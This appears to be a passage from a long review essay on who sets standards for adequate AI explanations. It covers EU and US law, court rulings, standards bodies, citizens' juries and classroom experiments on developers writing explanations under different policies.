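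The levels describe what people can ask a system and what kind of answer they get, but not whether anyone understands the answers. A nurse who learns a great deal from a clear leaflet at level 1 may be better prepared than one who gets confusing answers at level 4. A higher level also doesn't mean the answers are true, which is one reason Winikoff and colleagues wrote a more detailed scoresheet.

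The form has an item for each of the needs that various people have from explanations, drawn from IEEE 7001 and earlier interview studies. People wanted to know a system's limits, so one item records whether there is information on how well it works. Some wanted to know how to get a different outcome, so there is a box for "How to be?" questions, such as what an applicant would have to change to get a loan. Another box covers access to the system's developers, which interviewees valued.

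The form also includes a rating of how reliable the explanations are, low or high, with reasons. An explanation taken directly from the part of the system that made the decision deserves more confidence than one from a separate, simpler model. If a separate model is used, developers need to test whether its explanations match the real reasons for the decisions, and somebody has to judge how close the match must be for a "high" rating.

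A hospital could use the scoresheet as a specification by ticking the boxes it requires before it talks to suppliers. The scoresheet has no numbers or total, so a hospital can't use it to decide between a system that answers "what if?" questions and one that indicates how confident it is. Leaving out a total is probably wise, because adding up ticks would treat every need as equally important.

The interviews also raise a problem for any scheme based on fixed groups. Winikoff and colleagues report that Hoffman and his co-authors found that people take on different roles at different times. A radiologist is an end user on most days, but becomes something like an accident investigator after the system misses a fracture. An explanation that was adequate for routine use may be inadequate for that investigation.

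The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the most explicit about leaving thresholds to others. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It treats explainability as one characteristic of a trustworthy system and asks organisations to explain and document their models. But it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims.

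NIST expects organisations to follow any limits set by laws, regulators or professional bodies. Where there are none, organisations should define and document a reasonable tolerance themselves. Two hospitals could therefore follow the framework equally well and reach opposite decisions about the same fracture detector. This approach is close to the view of Hoffman and his co-authors, but it leaves a patient at the less cautious hospital with few grounds to challenge its decision.

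### European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency". *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) quotes that second phrase from the first draft, so it was still in the text after three years of negotiation.

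The word "sufficiently" has some meaning here because the law states a purpose. Even without a pass mark, we can tell that a system is not transparent enough for radiologists to interpret its output if most of them take a score of 70 to mean a 70 percent chance of cancer when it means something else. But the article does not settle whether a system is sufficiently transparent if 85 of 100 radiologists interpret its output correctly, or if all of them do except when the image shows a metal implant.

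For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight experts on law, compliance and AI. One complained that the EU AI Act does not specify "what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Others feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations to meet a vague requirement. Eight people, seven of them from the private sector, cannot represent everyone affected by the Act, but the wording of Article 13 makes the complaint understandable.

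Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed such a standard, a maker that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* includes transparency and human oversight among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards.

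These standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then a second one. The briefing gives the second as August 2025, but slides published by the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. By October 2026 the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the part on transparency, prEN 18229-2, as still under development.

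Partly because of this delay, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will now apply to credit scoring, recruitment and other listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A hospital may therefore have to wait some time for an official answer on what "sufficiently transparent" requires.

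Even the transparency standard may not set a required rate of correct interpretation. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) describes the companion draft on human oversight as "not specific to any particular sector". If the transparency standard is equally general, its drafters could hardly set one rate for both a hospital and a recruitment agency. They could more easily prescribe what information to supply and how to test whether deployers understand it.

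Article 13 of the EU AI Act concerns the organisations that use AI systems, called deployers, while Article 86 gives rights to the people they make decisions about. For most of the listed high-risk uses, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear how much a person must understand for an explanation to be meaningful.

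The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is older and uses similar language. People subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that a court has begun to interpret. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) found in *Explainability in AI Policies* that the regulation set no baseline for what kind of explanation would be enough, and that policies across the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom used similarly coarse notions of explanation.

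In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about this phrase, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because a credit agency, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. For example, the agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

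The judges based this standard on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their point of view and contest a decision. Someone who can't tell whether the agency used the wrong address has no basis for objecting. An explanation can therefore fail because it leaves a person unable to contest the decision, regardless of any pass mark.

This suggests that not every standard of adequacy needs a fresh policy decision. Once legislators have decided what an explanation is for, a court can derive much of the standard from that purpose. But legislators still had to choose the purpose. If they had wanted explanations only so that auditors could check a model, a complex formula might have been suitable. The Court also left trade secrets to case-by-case judgement. When an agency claims that an explanation would reveal one, a court or data protection authority must weigh the agency's interests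 against the customer's.

### The four-reasons guidance

Under Regulation B, part of American credit law, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. No particular number of reasons is required, but according to the regulation's official commentary, more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

This threshold applies to a very simple measure, the number of reasons on a page. It is guidance, so a lender may list five. Congress set a firmer limit in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A disclosure of the key factors that lowered a credit score may generally list no more than four, though a fifth may appear if the number of recent credit enquiries was one of the factors.

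The commentary's number depends on a factual claim about what helps people. Researchers could test it by giving refused applicants two, four or six reasons and seeing how many could correct a mistake or improve their next application. If six worked better, the regulator would have good grounds to change the guidance. But it would first have to decide what counts as help, because six reasons might be best for finding mistakes and two for deciding what to do next.

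With a limit of four, it also matters which four the lender chooses. The commentary allows several methods for lenders that use a points system. One is to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Another is to use the average of everyone who applied. The table uses invented points to show how these methods can give different answers.

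| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Card balances | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 28 |
| Income | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| Recent loan applications | 10 | 16 | 24 |

Both methods select payment history, card balances and length of credit history as reasons. Under the first method, the fourth reason is income, because the applicant is 8 points short on income and 6 on recent applications. Under the second, those gaps are 10 and 14, so the fourth reason is recent applications. The lender's choice of baseline could therefore affect whether the applicant looks for a better-paid job or waits a few months before applying again. The regulator has suggested how many reasons are enough but left the choice of baseline to the lender.

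The commentary also requires little detail in a stated reason. A lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. That would probably fall short of what the European Court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An explanation that satisfies the American law may therefore not satisfy the European one, even if applicants in both places understand it equally well. The two laws also differ in that an American lender generally has to act without being asked, while the European right begins with a request.

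### Who should decide

For most AI systems in the EU, the most detailed requirements will come from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in standardisation, and that these bodies lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make the value-laden choices about fundamental rights that it would involve.

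Companies can afford to send experts to years of committee meetings, while consumer groups and charities often can't. The European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard but cannot veto it. If a committee decided that a system is transparent enough when 80 percent of deployers interpret its output correctly, it would be deciding how much misunderstanding patients or loan applicants have to accept, and voters could not remove its members.

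Later events give this criticism some support. Someone who had been writing a report on AI standards asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC, and about the range of experts on their AI committee. That person then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

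The two associations have also shortened their procedure to make up for lost time. They can now skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the earlier enquiry stage has a positive outcome (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They call this exceptional and temporary, and note that the enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders. But comments from the enquiry will then have to wait for the next version of the standard, so a standard could be published with an error rate that a patients' group had correctly argued was unacceptable.

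There is still a good case for leaving the work to experts. A parliament cannot sensibly debate how to word a test question about metal implants, or amend a law whenever a new kind of explanation appears. Experts know which levels of performance are attainable. With a common standard, hospitals also don't each have to invent their own test, and a manufacturer can sell the same system in 27 countries.

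The experts' power is also limited. Elected legislators set the goal, and the JRC, the Commission's research service, says standards define how to meet the law's requirements in practice. Companies may show that they comply in ways other than following the standards. The Council's slides also mention a special task group meant to include more kinds of people in the AI committee. If no committee set a standard, each company would probably decide for itself what is sufficient, which is hardly more democratic.

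This argument is strongest for the parts of a standard that depend on technical knowledge, such as how to choose test cases and how many people to recruit. It is weaker for the acceptable rate of misunderstanding, because machine learning experts have no special knowledge of how much risk a patient should bear.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford tried to separate these tasks in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They considered letting standards bodies answer the hard ethical questions themselves, but thought this would lack democratic legitimacy. The bodies could instead record existing consensus, as one major standards body had usually done, but where there is no consensus, developers and users would have to decide.

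They recommended "ethical disclosure by default" instead. A standard would specify minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to each use would decide what level is acceptable. For a fracture detector, the standard might require the maker to report how often nurses predicted its errors, with separate figures for blurred images and images showing implants. Each hospital could then judge whether the results were good enough for its wards.

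This resembles Jeffrey's division of labour between scientists and the people who act on their results. It has a similar weakness, because whoever writes the reporting rules must choose what to measure. A standard that required figures on nurses' predictions but not on patients' understanding would make one kind of failure much easier to see than the other.

Disclosure also works best when the person who bears the risk can act on the information. A hospital can refuse to buy a fracture detector with poor results, but a loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's software and would gain little from a published report that 40 percent of refused applicants misunderstood the explanations they received. If the bank decides whether 40 percent is acceptable, the applicant needs someone else, such as a regulator or a court, to set a minimum standard that the bank cannot lower.

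## Studies of people who set or apply a standard for explanations

A regulator that wanted to set such a minimum could begin by asking the people it would affect. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did this in 2019 while preparing guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions. With health researchers in Manchester, it commissioned two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence on a policy question for several days and then vote. The juries considered whether AI systems should provide explanations even if that makes their decisions less accurate.

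### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, that each met for five days. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and comfort with automated decisions.

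Jurors first heard from four experts, one of whom argued for accuracy and another for explanations. They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use they chose between the same three imaginary systems. ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) gives the accuracy of each system. A full explanation let someone trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, while a partial one showed which factors mattered but not how. The table gives the number of votes.

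| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

A juror who preferred A to C for the rehabilitation programme accepted 20 more wrong decisions in every 100 to get a full explanation. Hardly anyone would accept that for decisions about strokes or kidney transplants.

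The jurors mostly considered what a person could do with an explanation. They thought a stroke patient needs fast, accurate treatment, and that doctors don't normally explain how they reached such a diagnosis. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came up. A rejected job applicant, however, could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could work on whatever had counted against him. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice. Accuracy mattered less to them in recruitment because they doubted there was one best person for a job.

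Some of this difference depends on facts that researchers could check. System A makes 25 errors in 100 decisions and system C makes 5. If people could use A's explanations to find and reverse 20 of its errors without overturning any correct decisions, the two systems would be equally accurate. That is conceivable for job applications, where there is time to appeal, but not for a stroke. A juror who chose C for strokes and A for offenders may therefore have had the same values in both cases.

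Someone also has to decide how to turn 36 votes into a policy. A got the most votes for the rehabilitation programme, but if everyone who voted for A or C had B as their second choice, B would beat A by 21 to 15 and C by 28 to 8 in head-to-head votes. The choice of panel matters too, as it does when examiners set a pass mark. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B after hearing the same evidence.

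The way the organisers framed the questions may have favoured accuracy. The ICO acknowledges that the wording may have led jurors to think of the majority who receive a correct decision. When it discussed the results with people from industry, some doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, but for the others they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, and not from applicants or offenders. Some experts also reject the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, because a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one.

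Doctors might vote differently from patients. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 percent preferred AI that explains itself, though nobody asked whether they would give up accuracy for it. Doctors often have to answer for their decisions and may want to be able to justify them. A hospital that consulted only its staff might therefore buy a less accurate system than its patients would want.

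Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should consider separate rules for each field, because a universal right to an explanation might go against people's wishes and interests. The jurors would probably agree, since none of them thought AI should provide an explanation in every context. But their votes set no standard for the explanations themselves, because the ICO did not ask them about content, format or timing. A company that accepted the verdict on recruitment would know that applicants should get a partial explanation, but not how many of them must understand it.

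Participants in more recent deliberations have mostly asked for something simpler. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that 24 Irish jurors spent 12 weeks in 2024 considering AI in healthcare and made 25 recommendations. Health Manager reported that they wanted patients to have the right to know when AI is involved in their care and, where feasible, to choose care without it. Participants in five discussions in Michigan, described in *Community perspectives on health AI*, also wanted to know when and how AI is used.

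EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 90 percent of 734 survey respondents in French-speaking Switzerland thought AI systems should always make clear that they are machines. Forty citizens then deliberated for four days and made 20 proposals under five headings, none of which was about how well AI should explain itself. A duty to disclose the use of AI is easy to check, because an organisation has either told a patient or not, but it doesn't settle how much the patient should understand.

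An Australian jury came closer to setting a threshold. According to Pulse+IT's *AI.Care 2023*, the jury wanted regulators to approve medical AI only if it performs "equal to or better than current standard healthcare practice". This threshold applies to performance, so a system could meet it without explaining anything.

### Ten weeks of drafting

Juries settle a policy only in outline, and someone must then write it in terms developers can follow. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett et al., 2024) describes a ten-week attempt to do this. Two undergraduates led the work, a sociology student on policy and a computer science student on engineering, and each was advised by a doctoral student and a professor.

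After a week of background reading, the team completed seven weekly rounds. In each round, the policy lead drafted a policy, the engineering lead questioned whatever was unclear or impossible, and he revised it. She then wrote explanations for one or more AI models, such as one that predicted sepsis or loan defaults, and gave evidence that the explanations complied with the policy. Often she also looked for loopholes by making an obviously bad model or explanation that still satisfied the policy. The whole team discussed the results before the policy lead started the next draft.

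The first drafts were naive, and the policy lead relied heavily on what he had learned in courses on healthcare. One draft called for a plain-language account of a tool's "step-by-step decision-making process". The engineering team could state that a model was in use and name it, but did not know what else to include. The policy lead also found it hard to avoid focusing on subjects prominent in the news, such as fairness and the origin of data. Half of the second week's policy was about disclosing data.

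Regular criticism helped improve the policy. The first week's version asked developers to indicate the "confidence" of each output, and the second week's asked them to disclose and justify how they scored it. The engineers pointed out that "confidence" could mean the model's own estimate, a score from the explanation tool or the model's accuracy. The policy lead tried "industry best practices" instead, but none had been agreed, so he eventually dropped the requirement.

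The two sides also discovered assumptions that neither had written down. An early explanation of a heart-disease prediction listed age and sex as the key factors. The policy team preferred a later one that happened to include cholesterol, because patients can do something about it, although the policy did not require factors that patients can change. The policy team also got the engineers to consider people who never use the system, such as a bank customer whose loan application it helps to reject. Both sides came to believe that a policy must state its purpose and whom it protects.

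From the first week, the team could recognise bad explanations, even though its members did not agree on what a good one would contain. In one test, the engineering lead deliberately trained a biased model to predict sepsis. She explained that the model gave heavy weight to age in people over 50 and ignored it in everyone else. The policy team could tell that something was wrong, and its questions helped expose the bias. Nahar and colleagues suspect that regulators could do the same.

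The policy team already had goals, including an unwritten assumption that explanations should help protect patients' health, before it had a satisfactory policy. Its early judgements that explanations were inadequate therefore don't necessarily contradict Hoffman and his co-authors. The team's ability to spot bad explanations is also uncertain. Its members presumably knew that the engineering lead sometimes set traps, and the paper doesn't report how many bad explanations they missed or how many good ones they distrusted. In the pension experiment, people who received empty explanations were as satisfied with the AI as those who received real ones, so an inspector might also catch a suspicious explanation and still approve an empty one.

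For several weeks, the team's evidence of compliance was whatever was easy to document, including accuracy figures, records of data sources, and charts from SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. Around the sixth week, the engineering adviser suggested asking how developers would ensure that users did not misunderstand the output. The team realised that charts could not settle this and that developers would have to test explanations on people. Nahar and colleagues call this a breakthrough, though makers of nonprescription drugs have long had to test their labels this way.

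Even so, the draft from the seventh and last round did not require evidence that explanations work. It was otherwise much better than the first draft, because it stated a purpose, asked for examples of good use and misuse, and covered people affected by a decision as well as the tool's users. But a developer could have complied by writing the required text without checking whether anyone understood it. The paper is inconsistent about this. One passage cites the draft as an example of a policy that calls for evidence that explanations serve their purpose, but the researchers' notes criticise the draft for not requiring it.

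The team tried one precise numerical limit, which had a good aim but made the explanations worse. The policy lead feared that developers would put users off with long documents, so he limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type. Anyone could check whether an explanation complied, but the engineering team couldn't fit in what it thought users needed, and the limit ruled out most charts. After the policy lead removed the limit, the explanations became longer but, in the team's judgement, easier to understand.

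The last draft kept a different formal requirement, that the explanation of how the tool makes decisions should be at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). Readability formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so "The tool saw a bad spot" would score very well, although a patient would learn almost nothing from it.

Nahar and colleagues are optimistic because two students with expert advice took only seven weeks to write drafts that everyone involved could accept. They don't recommend any of the drafts as a finished policy. Everyone involved was on the research team, so no patients, company lawyers or developers from outside the team had yet reviewed the drafts.

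### What developers did with the policy

Several of the same researchers then tested whether a more detailed policy leads to better explanations. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) studied 124 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had some work experience. The students had to explain an imaginary smartphone device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device uses a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender to rate the disease from 0 to 4. Each student spent about eight hours writing explanations of the device in general and of individual results. They also had to assess their own compliance with a policy.

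The researchers randomly gave each student one of six policies. The short version was one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It called for plain-language documentation, the name of whoever is responsible for the system, and explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long version added specific requirements, such as describing possible misuse and writing for untrained users at an eighth-grade level. Each version came with one of two purposes, preserving people's dignity or helping people and AI work together, or with no stated purpose.

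The researchers judged compliance with nine requirements, the last four of which appear together in the bottom row.

| Requirement | Share who met it | Did the long policy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and the model's role | 61% | Yes |
| Name the organisation responsible | Almost nobody | No |
| Explain individual results in a form that machine learning experts can follow | 68% | No |
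| Make explanations clear and accessible to end users | 2% | No |
| Give evidence of accuracy | 82% | No, although only the long policy asked for it |
| Describe the personal data used, limitations, ways to reduce them, and how to report misuse | Low for all four | Yes |

The students mostly supplied what they already knew how to produce. Nearly all included a picture of the eye with certain areas marked, often without explaining how to read it. Four in five reported Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of ratings agree beyond chance. Yet 81 percent named doctors, nurses or other medical professionals as their audience, and 48 percent named patients. The researchers had hoped for a plain statement of what the rating means, a warning that it could be wrong and advice on what to do next.

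A list of requirements made students more likely to include the listed items, though the evidence for personal data is weak (P = 0.046, one of nine tests). Telling them to write clearly made no detectable difference, even when the policy specified a reading level.

The stated purpose had almost no effect on the students' explanations. Students asked to help people and AI work together were more likely to mention limitations, but otherwise the researchers could guess a student's purpose only when the word "dignity" appeared. Although the students had the goal in writing, very few worked out what it required of an explanation. This casts some doubt on the idea that a clear policy goal will lead developers to a suitable metric.

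The students were also poor judges of their own work. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear and accessible, but the researchers agreed with only two. None had credible evidence of an eighth-grade reading level, although free tools can calculate reading level in seconds. One student argued that the individual predictions helped meet the requirement to name the responsible organisation.

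In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, Tjaden (2025) analysed the same 124 submissions and found that 58 percent of students with the short policy claimed that their explanations were effective for the policy's purpose, compared with 28 percent of those with the long policy, even though only the long policy asked for evidence of this. Tjaden suggests that students may have overlooked the purpose among the long policy's requirements. Another possibility is that students claimed less when they had to provide evidence. A regulator that relied on developers' own claims might conclude that the short policy worked twice as well, but the explanations were poor under both policies.

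The two papers also illustrate how much a count depends on the definition used. Tjaden found that half of the students had tested the model's fairness or its performance on subgroups, such as different ages or genders. Abba Omar and colleagues found that 21 percent reported separate results for subgroups.

### Stricter enforcement

The students had little reason to comply, because their grades depended on discussing compliance, not achieving it. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with stricter enforcement and the threat of a penalty. It added a seventh condition and brought the total to 194 participants.

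Compliance rose, and some participants improved their explanations by telling patients what to do next or telling nurses how good an image had to be. But most explanations were still poor because they contained too much jargon and information for patients and medical staff. Because this was a separate experiment, other differences between the two groups may account for some of the rise in compliance.

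Suppose an auditor gave one point for each of the nine requirements met. A developer with four points could reach seven by adding the manufacturer's name, a paragraph on misuse and an address for complaints. None of these additions would make the explanation of the diagnosis clearer to a patient who cannot understand what a rating of 3 means. Critics of regulation call this box-ticking, and it is a particular danger when some requirements are much easier to meet than others.

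The auditor could prevent this by making clarity a requirement that points for other qualities cannot offset, much as the FDA sets a separate target for each critical message on a drug label. But clarity was the hardest requirement to judge. Abba Omar and colleagues assessed it themselves, without testing the explanations on patients or nurses, and they acknowledge that their knowledge of the field may have made them harsher than ordinary users. The true share of accessible explanations could be higher than 2 percent, but it is probably still low, since many students offered patients a table of error rates.

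Hoffman and his co-authors could accept all of these results. The jurors had to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation, and the policy lead had to decide how long an explanation could be. Neither could get the answer from a measurement. But a threshold set by policy can still be a bad one, as the three-line limit was, and developers can meet a policy's requirements without achieving its aim. People who defend a metric by citing the authority of whoever set it therefore also need evidence that meeting the metric achieves the policy's aim.

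The drafting and classroom experiments have limits. One small team wrote the drafts, and students applied the later policies to a single device. A medical company would have designers, lawyers and clinical staff to help. Shortly before their first experiment, the students had practised with Anchors, a tool that marks the decisive parts of an image, which probably helps explain why 63 percent of them used it. Some students compared policies with each other, which may have hidden differences between the groups. But the students had been taught more about explaining AI than many working developers, so experience alone may not solve the problem.

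The researchers propose several safeguards. Nahar and colleagues want policy and technical specialists to work together for weeks, since a short workshop leaves little time to make mistakes and learn from them. They suggest recruiting students or other outsiders under expert guidance, partly to stop companies shaping the rules in their own favour. Abba Omar and colleagues want policies to define adequate evidence and recommend methods, such as interviewing users before writing an explanation and running a controlled experiment afterwards. Developers could also get a first critique from a language model or, like medical students, practise on people playing patients.

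The suggestions are sensible, but neither group has tested whether they lead to better explanations. Developers could also treat them as a formality. A developer who interviewed one nurse and tried an explanation on three patients would have followed the recommended process, even if two of the patients misunderstood their results.
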